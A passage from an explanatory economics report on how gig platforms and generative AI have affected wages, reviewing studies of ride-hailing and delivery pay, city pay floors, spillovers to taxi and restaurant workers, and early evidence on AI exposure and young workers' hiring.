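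It also leaves out everyone who never works through an app, such as taxi drivers and restaurants' own delivery staff, whose pay might fall because of the competition. They far outnumber platform workers, so a small effect on each of them could matter more than the 0.5 per cent. To account for the whole shortfall, though, platforms would have to have cut the pay of the other 96 per cent of workers by about a quarter.

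## What do platform workers earn, and what sets their pay?

The estimate that platforms lower average pay by about 0.5 per cent is based on the assumption that platform work pays a quarter less than the same people could earn elsewhere. Researchers have disagreed about the true figure for a decade, even when studying the same company's drivers. Drivers have no ordinary wage, so their estimated hourly pay depends on whether researchers subtract costs from takings and count time spent waiting.

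### One driver's day

Suppose a driver logs in to a ride-hailing app for ten hours, spending six driving to passengers or carrying them and four waiting. Her passengers pay $300 in total. The platform keeps 30 per cent, or $90, leaving her $210. She drives 150 miles, and fuel, repairs and the car's loss of value cost her 40 cents a mile, or $60, leaving $150.

| Hourly pay | Counting only time on a job (6 hours) | Counting all time logged in (10 hours) |
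|---|---|---|
| After the platform's share | $35 | $21 |
| After the platform's share and vehicle costs | $25 | $15 |

All four figures are defensible, but even $15 overstates a driver's pay compared with an employee's wage. A self-employed driver in the US pays both the employer's and the employee's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, which takes about another dollar an hour, and gets no employer benefits.

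A driver's hours and costs are both open to argument. Waiting is work if the driver has to sit in the car near the airport. But Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) point out in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* that some drivers leave the app on while they run errands, and some log in to two apps at once, so adding up their logged-in hours counts the same hour twice. A cost of 40 cents a mile may be about right for someone who would own the car anyway, but a driver who leased a car for the job should count the lease as well.

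### Why the estimates differ

*An Analysis of the Labor Market for Uber's Driver-Partners* (Hall and Krueger, 2016) used Uber's records to estimate that drivers earned an average of around $19 an hour in late 2014. Jonathan Hall was an Uber economist. The estimate counted all the time drivers were logged in, and subtracted Uber's fees but not the drivers' expenses.

In a 2018 study for the Economic Policy Institute, Lawrence Mishel also subtracted vehicle expenses and arrived at $11.77 an hour. Subtracting the extra payroll tax and the cost of modest benefits as well gave him $9.21, the equivalent of an employee's hourly wage.

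The two sides disagreed mostly about whether to measure pay before or after expenses, and their estimates were closer than these figures suggest. Hall and Krueger had estimated drivers' expenses but did not publish earnings after expenses. BuzzFeed News' *Here's How Much Uber Drivers Make, According To A New Uber Report* calculated this for a part-time driver with a minivan in Chicago, who earned $15.48 an hour, spent $4.02 of it on the car and kept $11.46. This is only one illustrative driver, but the result is within 31 cents of Mishel's national average.

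Some estimates were unreliable. In 2018 Stephen Zoepf and colleagues at MIT used a survey of drivers to estimate a median profit of $3.37 an hour. Hall objected that they had probably misread the answers to one question, and Zoepf recalculated the figure as $8.55 or $10, depending on the method.

Estimates of drivers' pay depend heavily on which costs are deducted. In New York, Hall and Krueger put Uber drivers' earnings at about $30 an hour. Four years later James Parrott and Michael Reich, economists advising the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission, put the median at about $14.25. Their figure was lower partly because Uber had cut its fares in the meantime, but also because they deducted the full cost of running a licensed car. They did so because most of the city's drivers worked full-time and many had bought a car for the job.

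### Recent figures and the value of choosing one's hours

*When everybody becomes a gig worker*, Snow's article for the business site Quartz, cites several figures from 2025. Human Rights Watch surveyed gig workers in Texas and found median pay of $5.12 an hour after expenses, about 30 per cent below the federal minimum wage. The bank Goldman Sachs reported that people who move into gig work typically earn 50 to 65 per cent of their previous hourly pay. The campaign group Working Washington (2022) had earlier estimated pay in Seattle at $9.58 an hour after costs.

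Human Rights Watch and Working Washington both campaign for higher gig pay, and the workers who answer such surveys may be unusually dissatisfied. Goldman's figure compares gig work with workers' previous jobs, which may no longer have been open to them. Taken at face value, it would mean that platform work lowers average pay by 0.7 to 1 per cent instead of 0.5, which is still a small part of the 27 per cent shortfall in the median wage.

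None of these figures includes the value of being able to start and stop at will. Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2019) estimated this value in *The Value of Flexible Work*, using Uber's records of when drivers chose to work and what each hour paid. From these choices they inferred the lowest pay each driver would accept in each hour of the week. A parent might drive for $12 an hour on a Saturday morning but refuse $40 when school ends. A driver gains the difference between actual pay and that minimum, and they found that this gain was more than twice as large as it would have been under less flexible arrangements. They also estimated that drivers would cut their hours by more than two-thirds if they had to work inflexible hours at the same pay.

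That is a large benefit, but it goes to people who chose this work and presumably care about flexibility more than most. In *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (2017), Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais offered applicants for call-centre jobs different combinations of pay and hours, and found that most applicants would give up little or no pay to set their own schedule. Someone who drives 60 hours a week to cover the rent also has much less use for flexibility than the parent. Low hourly pay on the apps is therefore weak evidence that part-time drivers made a mistake, but better evidence of hardship among people who depend on the apps for a living.

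### More drivers, longer waits

In most cities almost anyone with a suitable car and a clean record can start driving for a ride-hailing platform, and existing drivers can work more whenever they like. Drivers' hours respond strongly to pay. Angrist, Caldwell and Hall (2017), in *Uber vs. Taxi*, offered randomly chosen Boston drivers the option of paying a fixed fee instead of a commission, so that they kept more of each fare. The results implied that a 10 per cent rise in hourly earnings leads drivers to work about 12 per cent more hours.

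This makes it hard to raise drivers' pay by raising fares. Hall and colleagues followed 36 American cities from June 2014 to January 2017. Uber changed its basic fare in every one of them, at different times and by different amounts, so they could compare what happened in cities where the fare had just changed with what happened elsewhere. At first a higher fare raised hourly earnings, since each trip paid more. Drivers then worked longer hours, passengers took fewer trips, and after about eight weeks the gain had gone. Once the market had settled, a 10 per cent higher fare had these effects:

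| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of logged-in time spent with passengers | −7% |
| Average surge multiplier (the extra charge at busy times) | −2% |
| Passengers' waiting time | −6% |
| Total hours of passenger transport | −2.5% |
| Drivers' hourly earnings before costs | +0.7% (not distinguishable from zero) |

The changes in the first two rows cancel almost all of the fare increase, because 1.10 × 0.93 × 0.98 is almost exactly 1. The driver in the example would earn more per trip but spend more of her ten hours parked, so she would still make about $21 an hour.

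Two of the three researchers worked for Uber and owned shares in it, and the third was married to a former employee. Their conclusion also implies that fare cuts don't lower hourly earnings for long, which suits a company that wants to cut fares without being blamed for cutting pay. Uber made large fare cuts in January 2015 and January 2016, and average hourly earnings show no lasting fall after either. However, this pattern appears in the raw averages as well as in the statistical model, and later research by people with no such ties found the same mechanism in food delivery. The only sign that drivers gained a little from higher fares is that they kept working longer hours afterwards.

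If entry is this easy, hourly pay on the apps cannot stay far above what drivers could earn in other work they would accept, allowing for the value they place on flexibility. People with few alternatives will drive for low pay. Low platform pay is then largely a result of low pay in warehouses, shops and kitchens, so it cannot be the main cause of low pay in those jobs.

### When an algorithm sets each fare

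In the years that Hall and colleagues studied, a driver could work out the pay for a trip from its distance and duration. Uber has since moved to what it calls upfront or dynamic pricing, in which software sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for every trip. When Uber introduced the system in several American cities, Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch told The Markup (2022) that such software could learn the lowest rate a driver will take, though Toh added that there was no evidence of Uber doing so.

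The most detailed evidence comes from Britain. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, worked with a group that helps drivers use data-protection law to obtain their own records from Uber. They collected 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024, and compared the year before dynamic pricing arrived in February 2023 with the year after:

| Pay per hour, adjusted for inflation, before drivers' costs | Year before | Year after | Change |
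|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only time on a job | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Counting all time logged in | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

The share of logged-in time for which drivers earned anything (the second row divided by the first) fell from about 60 per cent to about 53 per cent. Longer waiting therefore accounts for most of the fall in hourly pay, and lower pay per trip for only a little. Binns and colleagues adjusted for inflation with the Retail Prices Index, which was rising about two percentage points a year faster than the Consumer Prices Index, so the true falls were probably somewhat smaller.

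Before dynamic pricing, Uber took a flat 25 per cent of each fare. Afterwards its median share rose to 29 per cent, and on some trips it kept more than half. The mean stayed at 25 per cent because on other trips Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share was largest on the most expensive fares. Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole period, 93 earned less per hour under dynamic pricing and 21 earned more.

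Drivers had also complained that they could no longer predict what a job would pay. To test this, Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on each year's trips to predict the next year's pay. The model trained on 2022 trips could not predict 2023 pay at all, but the one trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well. So what drivers had learned under the old system was no longer useful, but they could in principle learn to predict pay under the new one.

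The sample is small and consists of volunteers, who may have had more trouble with Uber than most drivers. Binns and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from other changes in the same months, such as the number of drivers. If the algorithm had only cut pay, free entry implies that some drivers would have left and the rest would have waited less. Waiting went up, so either more drivers arrived for some other reason or passengers took fewer trips. Drivers in the project blamed a recruitment drive, and Uber had little reason to limit recruitment because waiting drivers cost it nothing.

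In America the argument has been about how much of the fare Uber keeps. The National Employment Law Project (2025), a workers' rights group, cites Columbia Business School research which found that Uber's share rose from about 32 per cent when upfront pricing began to 42 per cent by the end of 2024. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) puts it at around 20 per cent and says it has been stable for years. The main difference is insurance, which Uber buys for each trip and does not count as part of its share. Uber says insurance took 31 per cent of the average fare in California and 15 per cent in Texas in December 2025. The Drive, a motoring site, reports an estimate from the data firm Gridwise of more than 20 per cent overall. Subtracting 20 points for insurance from 42 per cent leaves 22, so the two estimates of Uber's share may well be consistent. Uber also says that insurance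 costs per trip rose by more than half in a few years, which could explain much of the increase in the Columbia research. In either case the driver gets a smaller part of the fare, but a driver working alone would have to buy insurance too.

In 2026, Consumer Reports volunteers requested the same rides at about the same time. On 30 routes, the median difference between the highest and lowest groups of prices was 42.4 per cent. In its statement, written in reply, Uber said that prices change within seconds and that it does not personalise them. That denial concerns what passengers pay. Uber says its offers to drivers depend partly on how far away the passenger is, but it keeps the formula private, so outsiders can check it only with records like those the British drivers collected.

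### What self-employment removes

American minimum-wage and overtime laws cover only employees, as does the federal right to form a union and bargain. Contractors who agree on prices among themselves can break competition law. California passed a law in 2019 to make many gig workers employees, and gig companies spent $200 million on a ballot measure to undo it, as Snow recounts. Massachusetts and California have since let ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively while remaining contractors. In Britain, the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage for all the time they were logged in and available, but Binns and colleagues report that Uber still pays them only from the moment they accept a job. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, in force since December 2024, tells member states to presume that someone is an employee when the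 facts show that the platform controls the work, unless the company can prove otherwise. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive sets no rate of pay, so its effect on earnings will depend on each country's minimum wage and on how strictly its courts interpret control.

### Seattle's floor under each delivery

Several American cities have written special pay rules for drivers while leaving them self-employed, which gives economists something close to an experiment. Since 13 January 2024 Seattle has required delivery apps to pay at least 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile for each delivery, with a minimum of $5. The apps don't have to pay for the time between deliveries. For a delivery that takes 20 minutes and covers 4 miles, the app must pay at least $8.80 + $2.96 = $11.76 before tips.

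An, Garin and Kovak (2025), in *Delivering Higher Pay?*, used data from Gridwise, whose app helps drivers keep track of their work across several platforms. The data cover 4,492 delivery workers in Washington State from August 2023 to July 2024. An and colleagues compared couriers who had earned more than 80 per cent of their delivery income in Seattle with couriers who had earned less than 20 per cent of it there, before and after the rule. They left out work in the suburbs around the city when they measured this, since the rule might affect pay there as well. Their main results concern the busier half of couriers, 377 in Seattle and 908 elsewhere:

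| Busier Seattle couriers | Before the rule | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per delivery | $4.88 | +$4.09 |
| Tips per delivery | $5.13 | −$1.51 |
| Total pay per delivery, including bonuses and top-ups | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| Deliveries per month | 106 | −26% |
| Monthly delivery earnings | $1,072 | None after the first month |

Pay per delivery rose by 34 per cent, but the number of deliveries fell by 26 per cent, so total pay from deliveries was almost unchanged. Within the city, average base pay per delivery more than doubled, from $5.37 to $12.52. The increase for individual couriers was smaller because they made about half of their deliveries in the suburbs, where the rule did not apply.

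An and colleagues found no sign that couriers worked fewer hours, although that estimate is imprecise. On the two apps that record the details, couriers waited about five minutes longer between jobs and drove roughly a quarter of a mile further to reach the next one. Customers ordered less after the apps added a fee of about $5 to Seattle orders. Newcomers took the rest of the work that established couriers lost, and within three months they were doing most of the deliveries that Gridwise recorded in the city. Elsewhere in the state, established couriers still did twice as many deliveries as newcomers.

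Part of this result may be temporary. Uber Eats and Instacart stopped letting Seattle customers tip when they placed an order, and tips fell most on those two apps. Monthly earnings would have risen if tips had not fallen. An and colleagues suggest that the companies may have wanted to turn couriers against the rule, in which case tips might recover once the companies accept that it is permanent. Occasional couriers may have gained. Their pay per delivery rose about as much and they did not lose deliveries, but they made only about six a month, too few for a clear result. The sample covers perhaps a tenth of platform drivers in the state, mostly the committed ones.

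### New York's floor under the hour

In a simple model by An and colleagues, a minimum payment for each job can raise earnings only if there is some limit on new drivers and a 10 per cent price rise reduces orders by less than 10 per cent. Seattle had no limit on new couriers. New York's ride-hailing market met both conditions. The city stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars in August 2018, and a 2020 study by Koustas, Parrott and Reich, which An and colleagues cite, estimated that a 10 per cent higher fare reduced trips by only 6.8 per cent.

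The pay standard that New York introduced in February 2019, following Parrott and Reich's advice, also deals with waiting directly. The original formula for the least a driver could earn from a trip was

(63.1 cents × miles + 28.7 cents × minutes) ÷ share of working time spent with passengers

The city set the share of time drivers spend with passengers at 58 per cent, so a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes had to pay $13.34 ÷ 0.58, or $23. If the share had been only half, the same trip would have had to pay $26.69. A driver's hourly pay is pay per passenger hour multiplied by the share, so dividing trip pay by the share cancels it out. Extra drivers and longer waits then cost the company money instead of lowering the driver's hourly pay.

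The cancellation is exact only if the city keeps the share up to date, but the city revises it only occasionally. That gave the companies a reason to keep waiting time down before a revision, so they locked drivers out of the app when business was slow. A driver who is locked out earns nothing, and the time does not count as waiting. Bloomberg collected more than 7,000 screenshots of these lockouts, according to a summary on the news site TechYes.

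New York applied the same idea to food delivery in December 2023, with an hourly minimum that accounts for the time couriers spend waiting for orders. Chamber of Progress (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, found that hourly pay rose and idle time fell, while the apps shut out 28,000 workers and charged customers more. The group opposes such rules, so its figure of 28,000 calls for some caution, but it had no reason to exaggerate the rise in pay.

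The same few companies run much the same software in both cities, so the technology alone does not determine what the work pays. In Seattle, where anyone could still sign up, earnings returned to their previous level. In New York, companies had to pay for waiting time, and a smaller group of people earned more per hour. This comparison is not a controlled test, and the cities differ in other ways. For instance, tips make up more than half of delivery pay in Washington State but only about 12 per cent of ride-hailing pay, so companies had less scope to undo a pay rise for New York's drivers. It is also unclear how much New York's rules helped low-paid workers overall, because that depends on what the people the apps turned away did instead.

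## Do platforms lower pay or remove jobs for other workers?

Platforms may also affect the pay of the many people who don't work through them, and economic theory allows for either a rise or a fall.

Platforms can undercut existing businesses. If passengers switch from taxis to cheaper rides, taxis make fewer trips and their drivers earn less. If a restaurant sells more of its meals through a delivery app, it needs fewer waiters. As with automation, people who lose these jobs then hold down pay in the trades they move to. If so, pay or employment should fall clearly in the exposed trades and slightly in low-wage work overall.

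Platforms can also give workers an alternative to their current job, which economists call an *outside option*. Suppose a warehouse pays $16 an hour and its staff could earn $15 an hour after expenses by driving. If they value choosing their own hours at $2 an hour, the warehouse has to pay about $17 to keep them. This would raise pay across low-wage work, especially at the employers that had been paying least. The gain would probably be small, because driving pays little and a warehouse that already pays $20 would not need to raise wages to compete with it.

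Both things can happen at once. Uber might cut a taxi driver's takings and raise a cashier's wage in the same city.

### Taxi drivers

Uber opened in American cities one after another, so economists could compare cities it had reached with cities it had not. Berger, Chen and Frey (2018), in *Drivers of disruption?*, found that taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10 per cent after Uber arrived, relative to other cities, with no significant change in how much they worked. Their earnings also fell relative to those of bus, truck and tractor drivers, who did not compete with Uber, so a general local slump is an unlikely explanation.

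The data were less suited to the question than the design was, because they put taxi drivers and Uber drivers in the same occupation. According to an earlier draft, *Drivers of Disruption?* by Berger, Chen and Frey (2017), they came from a yearly census survey of one in a hundred Americans and covered the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2009 to 2015. In the draft, hourly earnings fell by up to 10 per cent among drivers employed by a firm and rose by up to 10 per cent among the self-employed, but many of the self-employed were probably newcomers driving for Uber.

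Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024), in *Driving the Gig Economy*, point out that looking only at employees does not solve this problem. In 2010 the American taxi and limousine industry had about 42,000 employed drivers and 163,000 self-employed ones, so the employees were a fifth of the total. They used tax records instead. They picked out self-employed people who had driven in both 2009 and 2010, before Uber had spread, and followed them until 2016. The estimates below are for a city where Uber had been operating for four years:

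| Effect of Uber | Drivers who earned under $12,000 in 2010 | Drivers who earned $12,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving the trade in a given year, cities without a cap on taxi numbers | +6.6 points | No clear effect |
| Yearly driving income of those who stayed, cities without a cap | About −$600 | About −$1,200 (almost 7%) |
| Yearly driving income of those who stayed, cities with a cap | None | About −$400 |

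The last row excludes New York, which had a cap but also required Uber drivers to pass a course, a drug test and a medical examination. Established drivers there earned slightly more after Uber arrived.

Caps on taxi numbers had protected drivers from competition, but they also left some passengers without a taxi. Uber may have found many of its customers among those passengers, which could explain why drivers in capped cities did not lose the most. Cities where anyone could already run a taxi had less unmet demand for Uber to serve.

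The income figures probably understate the loss per hour. Using expenses as a rough guide to distance, Abraham and colleagues estimate that drivers in uncapped cities drove about 80 more miles a week after four years with Uber. The figures also stop in 2016, and the number of self-employed drivers roughly doubled over the next three years.

Platforms clearly undercut taxi drivers, but taxi drivers were only about 0.15 per cent of American workers in 2010. If all of them had lost 10 per cent of their pay, the average wage would have fallen by 0.015 per cent, or less than half a cent on $24 an hour.

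### Restaurants in Brazil

Restaurants employ far more people than taxis do, and the best evidence about them comes from Brazil. *Digital Adoption, Labor Demand, and Worker Earnings* (Plotkin, 2026) linked a large delivery platform's records for 2018 to 2021 to the government's register of formal jobs, those that employers declare to the state. The study could therefore follow restaurants, their staff and the couriers.

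Plotkin matched each restaurant that joined the platform with a similar one in a region where no delivery platform operated then or for the next five quarters. After five quarters, the restaurants that joined had 6 per cent fewer staff than their matches. In-house hours had fallen by 7.6 per cent, but couriers' hours fully offset the drop. Waiters worked fewer hours and their wages fell by about 2.5 per cent.

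Cooks' hours did not change. Cooks prepare meals for both the dining room and delivery, so this suggests that the typical restaurant sold about as much food as before but delivered more of it. Restaurants with few others nearby kept their waiters, and their cooks' hours rose by 7.6 per cent, presumably because the app brought them customers who would not have walked past.

Staff whose employer joined the platform lost only about 1.5 per cent of their earnings. Three-quarters of those who left had another formal job within five quarters. Hardly any became couriers, so the platform mostly shifted work from waiters to other people.

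The larger losses were at nearby restaurants that had not joined the app, which a study of only the participating restaurants would have missed. Plotkin looked at restaurants that had not joined when many of their neighbours within a kilometre suddenly did. These restaurants were 5 percentage points more likely to close within about a year, and their staff lost 6.6 per cent of their earnings. Most staff lost much less than that, but those whose restaurant eventually closed lost 37 per cent.

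To compare losses with gains, Plotkin added up the changes in earnings over five quarters for each restaurant that joined. Couriers' gains are what they earned after vehicle costs, minus what they could probably have earned otherwise:

| Group | Change in earnings, as a share of the restaurant's previous wage bill |
|---|---|
| Staff of the restaurant that joined | −6.2% |
| Staff of nearby restaurants that did not join | −19.5% |
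| Couriers who had a formal job before | +2.2% |
| Couriers who had no formal job or had been laid off | +29.1% |
| Total | +5.7% |

Workers as a whole gained slightly, but men gained the equivalent of 14.7 per cent of the wage bill and women lost 13.7 per cent. Nearly all the couriers are men, while about 60 per cent of restaurant staff are women.

The total is much less certain than the losses, because it depends on what couriers without a formal job would otherwise have earned, which Plotkin estimated from household surveys. If they could have earned more than about half as much as couriers with formal jobs, the net gain disappears. The total also depends on how far the damage to other restaurants spreads. An alternative method, which counts lost jobs beyond the one-kilometre radius, puts the loss to formal staff of other restaurants at 21 to 30 per cent of the wage bill, instead of the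 15.6 per cent used in the table. With those figures, the gain would disappear or become a loss of about 9 per cent. Plotkin regards them as an upper limit, since restaurants may have been closing for other reasons.

The study period overlapped with the pandemic, but restaurants that joined before it cut their staff by at least as much. A bigger obstacle to applying the results elsewhere is that many people in Brazil work informally or have no job. They have a lot to gain from delivery jobs, and Plotkin thinks this probably makes the gains larger than in a richer country.

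Even if the losses were the same in the United States, they would explain little of the wage stagnation there. Restaurants and bars provide about one in thirteen American jobs. If all their staff lost 6.6 per cent of their pay, the average wage would fall by at most about 0.5 per cent, and by less in practice because restaurant pay is low.

### After losing a job

The apps benefited Brazilian couriers without formal work, and in American cities they quickly became a fallback for people who had just lost a job. Abraham and colleagues found that few people who lost jobs in mass layoffs took up taxi driving before Uber arrived, but many more started driving afterwards.

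In *Gig Labor*, Fos, Hamdi, Kalda and Nickerson (2021) measured how being able to drive for Uber affected laid-off workers' finances. They had the workers' credit and job records but not Uber's list of drivers, so they used Uber's rule on the age of cars. Someone with a 14-year-old car could drive for Uber and someone with a 16-year-old car could not, though the two were probably much alike in other ways. The researchers compared how the two groups' debts changed after a layoff, then checked whether the difference was larger in cities that Uber had reached.

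*When the Gig Economy Becomes a Safety Net* (Foster School of Business, 2025) reports that laid-off workers with access to Uber owed about $689 less than similar workers without it, were 3.3 per cent less likely to collect unemployment benefit, and were 4.9 per cent less likely to fall behind on payments. The effects were strongest in states with low benefits. These are averages over everyone who could have driven, and most of them probably never did, so the effect on those who did must have been larger. Estimating how much larger would require Uber's records.

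The longer-run evidence is less favourable. Fos and colleagues summarise a 2019 study by Emilie Jackson, who used tax filings to follow people receiving unemployment benefit. Access to gig work raised their income in the first year, but they earned less than expected in the second to fourth years. Jackson thinks this is because some of them stayed with gig work instead of returning to an ordinary job.

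These findings are consistent if gig work provides income at first but later delays the search for a better job. One difficulty in comparing them is that Jackson studied people who claimed benefits, and Uber made people less likely to claim, so the claimants in cities with Uber may have been a slightly different group, perhaps with worse prospects. Since claims fell by only about 3 per cent, this is unlikely to explain much of the result.

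Employers' attitudes to gig work could also hold people back. In *Will Gig Work Hurt My Future Career Prospects?*, Song, Lamb and Soltanzadeh (2025) ran two survey experiments in which participants judged invented job applicants. For a delivery job, recent gig work did not hurt applicants' chances. For jobs as a retail manager or graphic designer, participants preferred applicants with ordinary jobs to those who had recently done only gig work. They also rated applicants who had done gig work alongside an ordinary job above those with gig work alone.

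The experiments used invented applications, so they did not observe real hiring decisions. They also compared gig workers with people in ordinary jobs, but a laid-off designer often has to choose between driving for a platform and leaving a gap on the CV, and employers may dislike the gap more.

Roubaud, Razafindrakoto and colleagues (2024) concluded that platform jobs in Brazil do not help workers move into formal employment, and that working conditions tend to worsen over time. Their findings do not show that the couriers would have found formal jobs without the apps.

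### Pay across a whole city

There is much less evidence on low-wage work in general. *Spillover Effects of The Gig Economy* (Daniels, 2023), a preliminary draft, is the broadest attempt and uses payroll data for American urban areas from 2008 to 2019. After Uber arrived, employment at taxi firms fell by about 9 per cent, while earnings in restaurants and bars rose by 1.7 per cent, perhaps because people went out more when they could get a ride home. Across all industries, employment rose by 5.5 per cent, or about 4.8 million jobs, and earnings rose for both men and women.

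The jobs figure is hard to believe. It is more than twice the 1.9 million people who did gig work in a year, and it excludes Uber drivers because payroll data leave out the self-employed. Daniels suggests that workers' better outside options might be responsible. If so, the effect should have been concentrated in industries where many gig workers have their other job, such as retail and health care, but employment also rose in manufacturing, wholesale trade and utilities, which have little to do with taxi rides.

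A simpler explanation is that Uber went first to large cities, which were recovering faster from the 2008–09 recession. Daniels found that earlier changes in jobs and pay did not predict when Uber arrived. This suggests that the cities Uber entered first were not already on a different path, but large cities could still have pulled ahead afterwards for other reasons.

Uber's effect on unemployment gives indirect evidence about wages. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The economics of ride-sharing* (2024), reproduces the abstract of a paper estimating that Uber lowered a city's unemployment rate by between a fifth and a half of a percentage point. Economists have often found that wages are up to 1 per cent higher where unemployment is a tenth lower, say 4.5 per cent instead of 5. On that basis, Uber would have raised local wages by roughly 0.4 to 1 per cent, about enough to offset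 the 0.5 per cent loss in the earlier calculation for platform workers themselves. But the unemployment estimate also relies on comparing cities during the recovery, so it may have the same flaw.

The apps had less effect on unemployment in France. Allouard, Cecere and colleagues (2026), in *Deliver Us from Crime?*, studied the arrival of Uber Eats and Deliveroo between 2015 and 2019. Courier registrations rose sharply and unemployment fell among men, but total unemployment did not change significantly. If a platform barely changes the number of people looking for work, it is unlikely to change other employers' wages much. In Brazil, Plotkin found that average pay in the formal restaurant trade stayed about the same after the platform arrived, even though the trade lost 6 per cent of its jobs.

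The losses to taxi drivers and some restaurant staff are well established, but the effect on other workers' wages could be a small gain or a small loss. To account for the shortfall in the median wage, platforms would have to have caused a fall of about a quarter, and none of these effects comes close to that.

Researchers in America also have little room left to measure the apps' effects by comparing cities that got them at different times. Uber had reached at least 330 metropolitan areas by the end of 2019, so when delivery work took off in 2020, few cities without a platform were left for comparison. The American studies of Uber's arrival described here use data from 2019 or earlier.

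## What has AI done to wages so far?

Generative AI, software that produces text, images and computer code on request, reached the public when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Earlier software mostly took over work that followed fixed rules. A chatbot can also draft a legal letter or write a program, so it competes with office workers whom earlier computers often helped. Most studies of generative AI's effect on pay score each occupation's exposure to AI, then compare pay in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations before and after ChatGPT's release.

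### Exposure scores

Some researchers score occupations by what AI could do, starting from O*NET, an American government database that lists 20 to 30 tasks for each of about 830 occupations. For the most widely used scores, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had people and the language model GPT-4 judge whether a chatbot could at least halve the time each task takes. Tasks that would need extra software count half. If a job has 20 equally important tasks, and a chatbot could speed up 6 directly and 4 with extra software, the job's score is (6 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 20, or 0.4.

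Other researchers score occupations by what people use AI for. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes an index based on its users' conversations. An occupation's score is roughly the share of its tasks that people already do with Claude.

The two kinds of score agree only moderately. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, reports a correlation of 0.65 between Eloundou's scores and Anthropic's, so one accounts for about 42 per cent of the variation in the other. Anthropic's index gives computer programmers 0.75 and software developers 0.29, though both write code. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* warns that scores also depend on how researchers split jobs into tasks, and on whether a chatbot can judge its own abilities.

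A high AI exposure score does not indicate whether pay should rise or fall. Computers took over tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, and their pay moved in opposite directions. In *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025) found that people in highly paid jobs that need a lot of education are more likely to encounter AI at work, and that exposure is a minor predictor of higher pay. This is weak evidence that AI raised wages, because exposed jobs such as law already paid well before ChatGPT.

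### Fewer young recruits

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American employees a month up to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The two most exposed groups therefore had about 19 per cent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. Workers over 25 showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew.

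Employers mostly cut back by hiring fewer young people, as German plants did when they bought robots, and did not dismiss more of them. Employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand Claude a whole task. It held steady or grew where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work.

Base pay hardly changed. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, at all ages. Among young recruits, starting pay was not clearly related to exposure. Base pay excludes bonuses, overtime, commissions and company shares, which matter most in the highly paid jobs that AI affects, so these figures would not show, for example, a cut in bonuses.

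*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) presents its findings as descriptive and says that its evidence cannot yet show whether AI caused them. This caution is justified, because comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 18 percentage points to 9. The Census Bureau's nationwide American Community Survey shows a gap of only 2 points between 2022 and 2024, which is not distinguishable from zero, while the payroll data show 13 points over the same period. The payroll sample leans towards large firms and exposed occupations, so its young workers may have fared unusually badly.

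### What happened to pay

Apollo's paper has the most alarming estimate. Edlich and Slok counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on Anthropic's index. Only 11 of their 321 occupations did, including computer programmers, customer service representatives and financial analysts. They found that real pay in these 11 occupations, relative to other jobs, was 6.7 per cent lower in 2023–25 than in 2015–22. They describe this as slower wage growth, but it is a single drop in relative pay, not an annual change. They found no significant effect on employment.

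The result depends heavily on the cut-off Edlich and Slok chose. With a cut-off of 0.4 the loss shrinks to 1.9 per cent, and with 0.6 it is 1.7 per cent and not statistically significant. Their strictest definition therefore gives the smallest loss, although they suggest that stricter definitions pick out harder-hit occupations.

Pay in the occupations on their own list did not fall by that much after ChatGPT either. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay fell by an average of 0.9 per cent in the 11 occupations and rose by 0.4 per cent across all 321. It rose by 2.6 per cent for customer service representatives, who make up almost half of the 5.8 million workers in the 11 occupations. Much of the 6.7 per cent must therefore come from 2025 or from the years before ChatGPT, when relative pay in these jobs may already have been slipping. Real pay for writers and authors fell by 12.7 per cent between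 2022 and 2024, but they scored only 0.25 and so were in the comparison group.

The paper also reports an estimate for blue-collar work, although none of the 11 occupations is blue-collar. Splitting occupations into high and low exposure could not produce that estimate, so some of the regressions probably used the exposure score itself. If the main regression did too, 6.7 per cent would be the difference between a job in which nobody uses AI and one in which people use it for everything. The difference between the two actual groups would then be about 3 per cent.

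Scott Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reached a different conclusion in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (February 2026). He plotted wage growth since autumn 2022 against exposure to AI for 205 occupations and found no relation.

Davis then accounted for how much more each occupation pays experienced workers than beginners. The typical difference is 40 per cent, but it is under 10 per cent for fast-food cooks and over 100 per cent for lawyers. For each standard deviation of additional AI exposure, wage growth was 0.28 points lower in occupations that paid nothing extra for experience and about 0.2 points higher in those that paid a great deal extra. Davis thinks AI can replace what people learn from textbooks more easily than what they learn on the job, so it competes with beginners and makes experienced workers more useful.

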